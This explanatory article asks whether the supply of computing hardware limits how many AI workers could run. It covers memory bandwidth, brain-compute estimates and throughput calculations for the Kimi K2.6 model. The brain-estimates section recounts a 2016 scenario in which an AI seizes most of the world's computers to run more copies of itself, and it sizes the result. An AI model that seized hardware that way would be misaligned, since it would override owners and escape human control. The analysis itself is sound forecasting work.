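# Could a shortage of computing hardware limit how far AI replaces human work? Home processors, datacentre accelerators and the number of AI workers they could run

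## What limits how many AI systems can run

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, but each copy needs hardware for as long as it works. The number of AI systems that can work at once therefore depends on how much hardware exists and how much each system uses. Much of this hardware is in datacentres, in the form of accelerators, which are chips built for AI, such as Nvidia's GB200 or Google's TPU. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. Home computers are far more numerous and can also run AI models, though much more slowly.

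Estimates of how much human work this hardware could take over generally start from one division:

number of AI workers = computing power available ÷ computing power each worker needs

If a country's machines supply 1,000,000 units of computing power and each AI worker uses 100, the country can run 10,000 workers. If each worker needs only 10 units, it can run 100,000, and if each needs 1,000 units, it can run 1,000. A tenfold error in the count of machines changes the answer by the same factor. Someone who overstates the hardware tenfold and understates the requirement per worker tenfold overestimates the number of workers a hundredfold.

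The computing power each AI worker needs is usually less certain than the number of chips. Sales records help estimate the number of chips, but the power needed depends on which model is running and what it is doing. For example, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million sessions of the most capable models, or billions of sessions of efficient open ones.

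### One training run, many copies

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of stored numbers (also called parameters) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is the use of the finished model, which relies on the weights without changing them, according to *AI inference*, a glossary entry by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Because the weights stay fixed, any number of machines can load the same file and run the model at the same time, and nothing one copy does alters the others.

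Running a model also takes much less memory than training it. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, gives the example of LLaMA 2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights. Training it might take 40 GB for the weights, another 100 GB for the values the training method tracks and about 2.5 TB for intermediate results. Running it takes one copy of the weights, 26 GB, plus some working space.

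Training a model also takes far more arithmetic than running a copy of it. OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, according to figures collected in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). Using it takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, the unit of text a language model reads or writes, which is somewhat shorter than a word. The operations used to train GPT-3 would therefore be enough to process about 900 billion tokens. On this measure, a developer with enough machines to train a model has enough to run a great many copies afterwards. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects several forecasts of this kind, including one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected "many millions" of copies. However, another resource often runs out before arithmetic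 capacity does.

### Memory, bandwidth and arithmetic

A machine that runs a language model needs enough memory to hold the model's weights. It also needs memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can read from that memory, because it has to fetch the weights before it can use them. Finally, it needs enough computing power to do one multiplication and one addition for each weight in use, for every token.

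The usual measure of arithmetic speed is FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or operations on decimal numbers, per second). A FLOP/s figure is of little use without its precision, the number of bits each number occupies. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput. It also halves the memory the weights take up. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Patel and Singh report that some methods can compress weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy.

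Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides the weights into many blocks and passes each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them, called active parameters, for any one token. This reduces the arithmetic needed and, when a machine serves few users, the bandwidth. It doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use a different block, so all of them have to stay loaded. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB.

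These distinctions also affect the top line of the formula. Analysts often count the world's hardware in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, or about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, counts chips in this unit but switches to memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI research agents they could run. The choice of measure matters more as chips change. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Scaling the number of workers with H100-equivalents alone would have left out much of that growth.

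### Reading the input and writing the output

Inference has two stages that place different demands on hardware. In the first, prefill, the machine processes the whole input in parallel. Each weight it fetches from memory serves many tokens at once, so the limit is usually arithmetic. In the second, decode, it generates the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. The machine has to read the weights again for every token and does very little arithmetic with each weight, so the arithmetic units spend much of decode waiting for memory.

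The wait has grown relative to the time chips spend on arithmetic, because their arithmetic speed has risen faster than their bandwidth. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, while their bandwidth rose only 17-fold (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, expect the gap to keep growing.

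The machine stores intermediate results for every token so far, which saves it from reprocessing the entire text for each new token. This store, called the KV cache after the "keys" and "values" it holds, grows with the length of the text. For LLaMA 3 8B, which has 16 GB of weights at 16 bits, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 17 GB at 128,000. Newer designs compress the cache heavily, but an agent that works for hours through a large body of code or documents still builds up a large cache.

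Operators recover some of the wasted capacity by batching, which means serving many users at once so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. Throughput, the total tokens per second across all users, rises steeply but less than in proportion to the number of users, because the machine must also store and read a separate KV cache for each one. In the How To Scale Your Model example, eight of Google's TPUs running LLaMA 2-13B could in theory produce about 200 tokens per second for one user and 660 for eight users together. With a cache one-fifth the size, the figures are 240 and about 1,430.

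The computing power an AI worker needs depends heavily on how much text it has to process at once. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6 running on all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Those chips could generate about 20 billion tokens per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, with inputs of 128,000.

### The machines

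The general-purpose processor, or CPU, in a home computer finishes individual instructions quickly. The University of Illinois course text *AI hardware* explains that a graphics processor, or GPU, gives up some of that speed to complete far more operations in total. Accelerators descend from GPUs or follow the same principle. When AI systems write text, though, the difference in the memory attached to each chip matters more.

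A CPU reads from ordinary system memory, such as DDR5. In Ma and Patterson's ballpark comparison, one current DDR5 module holds 64 GB and delivers 51 GB per second. A home computer usually reads from two modules at once. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. A single stack of the newest generation holds 48 GB and delivers 1,638 GB per second, 32 times the DDR5 module's rate, and an accelerator carries several stacks. HBM is also expensive and hard to make, so its supply limits how many accelerators the industry can build.

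Two kinds of home machine fall between these. A gaming GPU has its own fast memory, but not much of it. Codesota's hardware register, *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026), lists 32 GB for Nvidia's RTX 5090. In the other kind, the processor and graphics unit share one large pool of memory, which can hold bigger models but is slower to read. The table's accelerator figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and its figures for the rack, a cabinet of 72 connected accelerators, come from Epoch AI. The bandwidths for the gaming GPU and the shared-memory machines are the makers' specifications.

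| Machine | Example | Memory | Bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer using its CPU | Two DDR5 modules | Often 16–32 GB, up to 128 GB with 64 GB modules | About 100 |
| Gaming GPU | Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | About 1,800 |
| Home machine with shared memory | Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | About 270 |
| Home machine with shared memory | Apple Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | Up to 512 GB | About 820 |
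| Accelerator | Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 |
| Accelerator | Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 8,000 |
| Rack of accelerators | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 13,400 GB | 576,000 |

Kimi K2.6, at 500 GB, is too large for the gaming GPU or a single B200. It would barely fit in the largest Mac, leaving about 12 GB for the KV cache and everything else. The rack could hold 26 copies, but in practice an operator loads fewer and fills the remaining space with the caches of hundreds of users, which makes large batches possible. A home machine normally serves one person, so it produces only one token each time it reads the weights, and its disadvantage is larger than the difference in the bandwidth column. Datacentres can also run prefill and decode on separate machines suited to each. Personal AI computers often have to do both on the same hardware, according to *HyPAIC* (2026), a proposal for a home machine able to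 run trillion-parameter models.

### What counts as a worker

Hardware estimates usually first give the number of concurrent agents, which are continuously running sessions of a model that carry out tasks. Converting agents into human workers requires further assumptions. An agent can run all 168 hours of a week, so by hours alone it supplies about 4.2 full-time equivalents of 40 hours each. It may also work faster or slower than a person, and make more mistakes.

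There is also no agreed test of when a system is "human-level". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI progress is outpacing benchmarks and that their reliability is increasingly in doubt. Anyone estimating how many AI workers could run therefore has to state what work they are counting.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses two definitions of a worker, which give very different numbers for the same hardware. The first equates a worker with the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on software tasks used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day. A worker under the second definition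 therefore needs between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as under the first, which reduces the number of workers by the same factor. Neither definition is clearly right. GPT-5 could translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would amount to, so for translation even the first definition may overstate the tokens needed.

### Compute-limited and capability-limited work

The division gives the number of AI workers that could run, but does not show whether they could do a particular job. Replacement of human work is compute-limited when models could do more of it but there are too few machines, and capability-limited when machines are available but the models cannot do the work.

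A shortage of computing power can limit some tasks while the model's ability limits others. An insurance office might have a model that drafts letters as well as the staff do but cannot judge the damage to a flooded building. If the office cannot get enough computing time at a price it will pay, computing power limits the letters, and ten times as many machines would clear the backlog. The extra machines would not help with the inspections, which need a more capable system. Epoch AI gave the same caution with its figures for GPT-5, noting that people could do many tasks that the model could not do with any amount of computing power.

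The distinction between capability-limited and compute-limited tasks is not sharp, because extra computing power can make a model more capable. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which improves the result but uses many more tokens. A model may fail at a task when it answers at once and succeed when it can write a hundred times as much text. The task then moves from the capability-limited group to the compute-limited one, and each AI worker doing it needs much more computing power. Efficiency gains reduce that requirement, since a smaller model that can do the same task frees machines for other work. Work can also stay with people when neither limit applies, for example because the law requires a human signature or customers prefer a person.

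## Estimates from the human brain and the world's stock of computers

Long before any AI system could do a person's job, forecasters estimated how many AI workers the world's computers could run. They had no capable model to measure, so they estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to perform to match a human brain, then divided the world's total computing power by that number.

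Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, applied the method in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (2016) to a familiar scenario in which an AI seizes most of the world's computers to run more of itself. Grace gave two reasons for starting from the brain. It is an existing example of hardware that produces intelligent behaviour, so it provides at least some evidence. Some kinds of AI, especially a software copy of a brain, might also be about as efficient as the brain.

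### Counting the world's computers

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López made the most detailed count, an inventory of 60 categories of information technology covering 1986 to 2007. They found that the world's computing devices could carry out about 2 × 10²⁰ instructions per second in 2007, up from 7.3 × 10¹⁴ in 1986. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, which treats an instruction as similar to a FLOP, reports that devices dedicated to particular jobs supplied 32 times as much of this capacity as general-purpose computers did. General-purpose computers, which could easily have been reprogrammed to run an AI system, therefore supplied only about 6 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second.

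AI Impacts estimated the world's computing capacity at the end of 2015 from spending on hardware. The world spent somewhere between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on hardware that year, and the cheapest hardware cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s. If buyers mostly chose the cheapest, they bought 1–5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Assuming that machines last about three years, AI Impacts multiplied this by three to get a total of 3 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

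Some buyers surely paid more than the lowest price, and they probably bought less in earlier years. AI Impacts thought correcting for this could lower the estimate by less than a factor of four. But the lower estimate would have put the bottom of the range below Hilbert and López's count for 2007, and the world's stock is unlikely to have shrunk since then. The group therefore settled on 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

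Compared with the earlier count, this range implies that capacity grew by only 0% to 25% a year after 2007, whereas Hilbert and López had found growth of 61% a year for general-purpose computers and 86% for the rest. Vipul Naik, who built on their figures, had estimated 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP/s for 2014. AI Impacts rejected that estimate because so much hardware would have cost at least 13% of world output. Either growth slowed sharply or one of the methods is inaccurate, and AI Impacts could not tell which. It has since marked its own inventory as out of date and possibly inaccurate even for 2015.

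AI Impacts' later inventory, *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), covers only graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, not CPUs. For each year, AI Impacts multiplied spending on GPUs by the FLOP/s bought per dollar and by the share of that year's GPUs likely to still be working. The total is about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹, and TPUs account for less than 1% of it. The GPU figures are for 32-bit operations and the TPU figures for 16-bit ones. AI Impacts later added that both probably reflect maximum speeds, which chips rarely reach in use.

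### Fifty million minds or a few hundred

Grace divided the 2015 total by published estimates of the brain's computing power, which ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s with a median of 10¹⁸. The highest hardware estimate and the lowest brain estimate give about 50 million extra minds, less than 1% of the world's population at the time. The median brain estimate gives between 200 and 1,500, and the highest gives less than a thousandth of one mind.

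On the median estimate, someone who seized every computer in the world would gain about as many minds as a company could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year (Grace's example was Facebook). On the assumptions Grace found most plausible, the number of such minds would still be below the human population after fifty more years of growth. Grace warned readers not to trust a projection that long, and called the whole exercise sketchy and probably inaccurate.

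The hardware figures in this calculation differ by a factor of 7.5 and the brain figures by a factor of more than 300 billion, so a better count of the world's computers would barely have narrowed the answer.

### Why brain estimates differ so much

Chip designers define what counts as an operation, so they know how many a chip performs per second, but nobody has a comparable unit for the brain. The brain's nerve cells, or neurons, send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. Most estimates count these signals and assign some amount of computation to each. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ synapses per neuron and one spike per second to get 10¹⁵ operations per second. Other researchers think much more detail matters, including the chemistry inside each cell.

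Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed about 30 earlier estimates, some of which are in the table. Some researchers counted calculations and others FLOPs, but this matters little compared with the differences between the estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Signals crossing synapses | 10¹² to 10¹⁷ |
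| Computation needed to do the retina's job, scaled up to the whole brain | 10¹⁴ |
| Communication between neurons, compared with that inside computers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Simulation of the brain as a network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Interactions between proteins | 10²¹ |
| Simulation that includes the brain's metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| Real-time simulation of the brain's molecules | 4 × 10²⁹ |
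| Simulation of the random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The estimates in the first row differ mainly in their figures for the number of synapses and how often neurons fire. Their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they all use the same basic approach and would all be unreliable if it were wrong.

Much of the remaining spread comes from people answering different questions. Copying a particular brain, perhaps with its memories and personality, may require reproducing a great deal of biology, whereas a machine that does the same tasks needs only to produce the right outputs for given inputs. The computing power needed for the tasks is what matters for replacing human work, and the rows for detailed simulation are of little help in estimating it. The median of 10¹⁸ that Grace used equals the figure for simulating a network of spiking neurons, so it may be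 too high for a machine that only has to do the work.

Neuroscientists cannot yet determine how much of the brain's detail a computer would have to reproduce to perform the tasks. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but at the time of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the standard methods of their field on a simulated 6502, an early microprocessor that engineers understand completely. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, the methods did not reveal how it processed information.

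Some experts assume that a simple model of the neuron is enough unless evidence shows it needs more detail, while others assume that the cell's full complexity matters unless evidence shows that any of it can be left out. Conclusive evidence is rare either way, so their conclusions depend largely on which assumption they start with.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. The report compares four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does.

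The one that carries most weight starts from the brain's mechanisms. Carlsmith took 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, and allowed 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike that crosses a synapse:

10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1–1 spikes per second × 1–100 FLOPs = 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The allowance per spike has to cover everything the neuron does with the signal, including the way synapses change as a person learns.

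Another approach starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up to the whole brain. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes a billion calculations per second, and multiplied this by 100,000 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gave such estimates less weight because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. The visual cortex is more typical, but it is less clear what it computes.

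By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Since the brain runs on about 20 watts, Anders Sandberg calculated that it can perform at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain would require more computing than this, but noted that the argument is not conclusive. He discussed the fourth approach, which compares the flow of signals in the brain with that in computers, only briefly.

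Carlsmith, a philosopher, concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%. He stresses that these are judgments about an unsettled science, and the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

Carlsmith compared the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. A builder who works out how many bricks would do the job of the steel might learn that 100,000 are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. Similarly, a computer that works differently from the brain might do the same tasks with much less arithmetic.

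Carlsmith also assumed that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, so the estimates are not enough to determine which actual machines would suffice. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the connection strengths of all the synapses, so his program had to recreate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

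### Could one gaming GPU be enough?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued from Carlsmith's figures that a single gaming GPU would probably be enough to run a future AI system that could do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that researchers would first have spent a few years making the system's algorithms efficient.

Byrnes thought 10¹⁴ was a better estimate of the number of synapses than 10¹⁵, and that each passes on about 0.1 spikes per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes crossing synapses per second. Byrnes then allowed one FLOP per spike, where Carlsmith had allowed up to 100. In one model of the neuron that Byrnes finds plausible, synapses do little more than simple logic, such as checking whether several signals arrive together. Byrnes's estimate for the brain is therefore at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

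Byrnes considers even this a very conservative upper bound, because an engineer who understood the brain's algorithms would not need to imitate its neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them would take vastly more work to get the same answer. Byrnes later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, and a programmer trying to reproduce its behaviour exactly had trouble doing so in real time on a 3-gigahertz computer. Less exact imitations had run the same games well on the 25-megahertz computers of the 1990s. Byrnes guessed that not having to imitate neurons might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, but admitted to giving no justification for that number.

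Nvidia's RTX 4090, the top gaming GPU at the time, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32 bits, close to Byrnes's upper bound. If the argument is right, people already have hardware at home that could run a human-level AI and lack only the software.

Other estimates were much higher. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human-level system five years after its first demonstration. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith had consulted, thought that each synapse needs about 1,000 operations per second, or 10¹⁷ for the whole brain. Most of that is for learning and memory, which involve complicated processes inside the cell. Dalrymple's figure for running a brain that has finished learning would be much lower. An AI system that only applies what it learned in training might therefore need much less than one that keeps learning on the job.

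The most serious objection, raised in the comments on Byrnes's essay, is about memory bandwidth. A single mind thinking one thought after another uses each connection strength once and then needs the next, like a language model writing for one user. At about one byte per operation, a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would have to read 10¹⁴ bytes per second. The RTX 4090 reads 10¹², so the model would need about 100 cards. The commenter added that most pairs of neurons are not connected, and that GPUs handle such sparse networks badly. A GPU that filled in the missing connections with zeros might have to perform 10¹⁷ operations per second.

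Byrnes replied that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. Language models hold much of what people know about grammar, vocabulary and facts. Byrnes guessed that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores this kind of knowledge, and that a compressed model could hold one person's share in 10¹⁰ bits. Scaled up to the whole cortex, that makes about 10 GB. The RTX 4090 could read all of it 100 times per second, which Byrnes thought was very likely enough for thinking at human speed.

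The commenter disputed that the amount of information determines how much a machine has to read. A program can often save work by storing the same information in a larger, less compressed form and looking up only the part it needs. The brain might have its many synapses for that reason, in which case a compact version would need more arithmetic. Byrnes answered with a comparison to GPT-3, estimating that one step of the model, including the calculations needed to learn from it, takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. A tenth of the cortex would use ten times as many in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take, so if the brain uses extra memory to save arithmetic, it seems to save little. The commenter's own figures put the GPT-3 step and the tenth of the cortex roughly level.

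Another commenter, an engineer who works on inference chips, estimated the brain's storage at 68 terabytes, assuming one byte per connection. The engineer calculated that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic, but that holding the data would take about 960 datacentre GPUs.

Memory is the weaker part of Byrnes's argument. Byrnes later considered 100 GB instead of 10 GB and thought it made little difference, but 100 GB would not fit on an RTX 4090, which has only 24 GB of memory. The open model Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB, which is between Byrnes's figure and the engineer's, and it still cannot do everything a person can. A future algorithm might need less memory, but nobody has shown that such an algorithm exists.

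The bandwidth objection is also much stronger for a home machine than for a datacentre, because it assumes that the hardware runs one mind at a time. A datacentre can use batching to run hundreds of copies together, using each reading of the weights for all of them.

### The division with current chips

Epoch AI now keeps a much better inventory of AI chips than Grace had. It estimates the number of chips from Nvidia, the largest seller, by dividing Nvidia's AI hardware revenue by the estimated price of each chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the result with figures announced by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Outside China, the calculation gives 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation and 2.5 million of the next one by October 2025, while Huang had announced 4 million and 3 million.

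By the end of 2025, the industry had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, and chips equal to roughly 16 million were in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The second figure is lower because it allows three months for installation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its count on a peak rate of 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for each H100. At that rate, the 20 million could perform 4 × 10²² operations per second in total, or half as many at 16 bits.

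| Operations per second for one mind | Minds at 8 bits | Minds at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes's upper bound) | 400 million | 200 million |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure) | 40 million | 20 million |
| 10¹⁸ (the median Grace used) | 40,000 | 20,000 |

These estimates assume that every chip runs at full speed all the time and that nobody uses any for training. Counting only the chips in operation lowers the estimates by a fifth. Updating them to the end of 2026 would raise them about 2.6-fold, if the stock has kept growing at the yearly rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The count also leaves out gaming GPUs, which should be included if Byrnes is right that one card can run a mind.

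If each mind does the work of 4.2 full-time employees, the first row at 8 bits is equivalent to about 1.7 billion full-time workers, close to half of the world's workforce. The second row is equivalent to about 170 million and the third to 170,000. Hardware would not hold back the replacement of human work for very long if Byrnes's figure is right, but it would prevent almost all of that replacement if the median that Grace used is right.

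The choice of precision matters because brain estimates do not specify one. The engineer in the discussion of Byrnes's essay guessed that a synapse works to no better than 8 bits, which would justify the middle column. But AI Impacts counted GPUs at 32 bits, so much of the apparent tenfold growth from its 4 × 10²¹ for 2023 to the 8-bit figure of 4 × 10²² here comes from chips that do less precise arithmetic much faster. By Nvidia's specification, an H100 performs only about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, a thirtieth of its 8-bit rate. Twenty million of them would supply 1.3 × 10²¹, less than AI Impacts' total for 2023, which included gaming GPUs.

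### What brain estimates leave out

The method gives an order of magnitude at best, and it cannot show what a particular model needs. It can show that the world's AI chips could run far more than a few hundred minds, even on the median brain estimate, but only a few dozen if each mind required 10²¹ or more.

Kimi K2.6 performs about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations for each token. At Epoch AI's rate for human thought, 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, it needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second to generate its output, 1/200 of Byrnes's upper bound. At 8 million tokens a day, the most that Epoch AI assumed for software tasks, it needs about 2 × 10¹³. Neither figure includes the work of reading the input or consulting the KV cache. A model can therefore produce text at the speed of human thought with much less arithmetic than any of these estimates allows for a whole brain. This does not prove that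 the brain estimates are too high, because the model cannot do all of a person's work.

Memory limits, however, could make the 400 million in the table too high. At 10¹⁴ operations per second for each mind, 20 minds would share one H100, whose 80 GB of memory leaves 4 GB for each. The minds could share a set of weights across many chips, but 4 GB would not hold even the 17 GB KV cache that the much smaller LLaMA 3 8B builds up over 128,000 tokens. Unless newer designs shrink the cache to a few gigabytes for minds that work with long texts, memory would limit the number of minds per chip before arithmetic did.

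## Calculating the speed gap between accelerators and home processors

Estimates for an existing language model can be much more precise than those based on comparisons with the brain, because the model's developer publishes the number of weights and chip makers publish how fast their chips calculate and read memory. These figures give the maximum speed at which a machine could run the model. Real machines run slower, sometimes several times slower, but the maximum speeds show where the gap between an accelerator and a home computer comes from.

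### Arithmetic time and reading time

At each step a machine reads weights from memory and does arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, fetching the weights of the next layer while it works on the current one, so the step takes about as long as the slower of the two jobs. Epoch AI uses this rule in its estimate of inference capacity, and Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from the same one:

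time per step = arithmetic time or reading time, whichever is longer

arithmetic time = 2 × active weights × tokens processed ÷ FLOP/s

reading time = (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

When a model writes for one user, it processes one token per step, and reading takes far longer than arithmetic. SemiAnalysis lists a single GB200 accelerator at 8 TB per second and 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. In the time this chip needs to read one 4-bit weight, it could do the arithmetic for about 310. The arithmetic therefore hardly matters, and for short texts the KV cache is small enough to ignore. That leaves a simple formula:

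highest speed for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

The idle arithmetic units can serve other users. Erdil gives the batch size at which the two times become equal, for a model that uses all its weights for every token:

critical batch size = bytes per weight × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For the GB200 at 4 bits this comes to about 310 users, and for an H100 at 8 bits to about 300. Up to that number, adding a user barely lengthens each step. Beyond it, adding users doesn't increase the chip's total tokens per second, so everyone waits longer for each token. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the H100 needs more arithmetic per byte than its predecessor, the A100, to keep its arithmetic units busy. Nvidia's newer GB300 rack continues the trend, with 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than the GB200 rack but the same bandwidth.

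Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches. They divide their weights into blocks called experts, and different tokens use different experts. A large batch therefore makes the machine read nearly the whole model, though each token uses only a small part of it. The lecture notes in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* (2026) include a rule of thumb from Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, that the critical batch is about 300 times the ratio of total to active weights. For Kimi K2.6 the ratio is 31, which gives a critical batch of nearly 10,000 users. The rule leaves out the KV cache and the work of reading the input, both of which make a large difference in practice.

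### Kimi K2.6 on a rack of accelerators

Epoch AI's calculation includes them. It assumes that each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000, and that a GB200 rack, with its 72 accelerators, runs the model. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*, the model card, confirms the main inputs: 1 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active, in 61 layers. Nvidia gives the rack's bandwidth as 576 TB per second, so one reading of all 500 GB of weights takes

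500 GB ÷ 576 TB per second = 0.87 milliseconds.

Writing 1,000 tokens for each user takes 1,000 readings, or 868 milliseconds, regardless of how many users share them. Everything else in the calculation grows with the number of users.

Epoch AI rounds its intermediate figures, and some of them are inconsistent. It uses 0.3 milliseconds for the arithmetic of writing the output in one place and 0.5 in another. It also gives a KV cache of 280 MB for 8,000 tokens but only 265 MiB (278 MB) for 8,500, although a longer text needs a larger cache. The middle column of the table is recalculated from Epoch AI's inputs, with the cache scaled to about 300 MB for 8,500 tokens.

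| Work for one batch | Recalculated (milliseconds) | Epoch AI (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights 1,000 times, for the whole batch | 868 | 868 |
| Reading the KV cache 1,000 times, per user | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic for 8,000 input tokens, per user | 0.89 | 1 |
| Arithmetic for 1,000 output tokens, per user | 0.28 | 0.3 or 0.5 |

For the input, the arithmetic of multiplying by the weights takes 0.71 milliseconds per user. Attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones, adds 0.18 milliseconds. For the output, attention takes longer than multiplying by the weights because Kimi K2.6 works directly with its compressed KV cache. This roughly quadruples the arithmetic of attention but greatly reduces the amount of data read from memory.

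At this length of text, arithmetic never limits how fast the rack writes output. Each additional user adds 0.52 milliseconds of reading and only 0.28 milliseconds of arithmetic, so reading takes longer at any batch size. Arithmetic becomes the overall limit only because the same rack also has to process the users' inputs.

### Chunked prefill and speculative decoding

If an operator runs prefill and decode one after the other, the memory is mostly idle during prefill and the arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode. With chunked prefill, the operator cuts new inputs into pieces and processes them while generating output for the current batch. The rack then fetches the weights to generate the next tokens and also uses them to process the new inputs.

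With Epoch AI's rounded figures, a batch of 870 users takes 2.2 seconds if the two stages run in turn. If they overlap perfectly, the total is the larger of two sums:

arithmetic: 870 × 1.5 milliseconds = 1.3 seconds

reading: 869 milliseconds + 870 × 0.5 milliseconds = 1.3 seconds

The two are equal, so Epoch AI estimates that larger batches stop helping at about 870 users. The rack then produces 870,000 tokens in 1.3 seconds, or about 670,000 per second. Using 0.3 milliseconds for the output arithmetic raises the estimate to about 1,100 users, and using the unrounded figures raises it to about 1,300, so the batch size is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5.

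Epoch AI's more detailed calculation accounts for attention work that cannot be merged in this way. It gives 610,000 tokens per second in one passage and 640,000 in another. Adjusting for losses in real benchmarks lowers the result to 400,000.

Longer inputs change the crossover more than rounding does. Epoch AI finds that at 25,000 input tokens, about 130 users are enough to reach the arithmetic limit. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the attention arithmetic for an input grows with the square of its length. Erdil notes that models with this kind of compressed cache are unusually likely to reach the arithmetic limit before the bandwidth limit on long texts.

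Speculative decoding shortens the 868 milliseconds. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. Like prefill, this check processes several tokens for each reading of the weights. The large model accepts the tokens that match its own predictions, and each accepted token saves a step. Epoch AI says that good implementations triple decode speed at a fixed batch size but raise total throughput only 1.6- to 2-fold, because prefill gets no faster.

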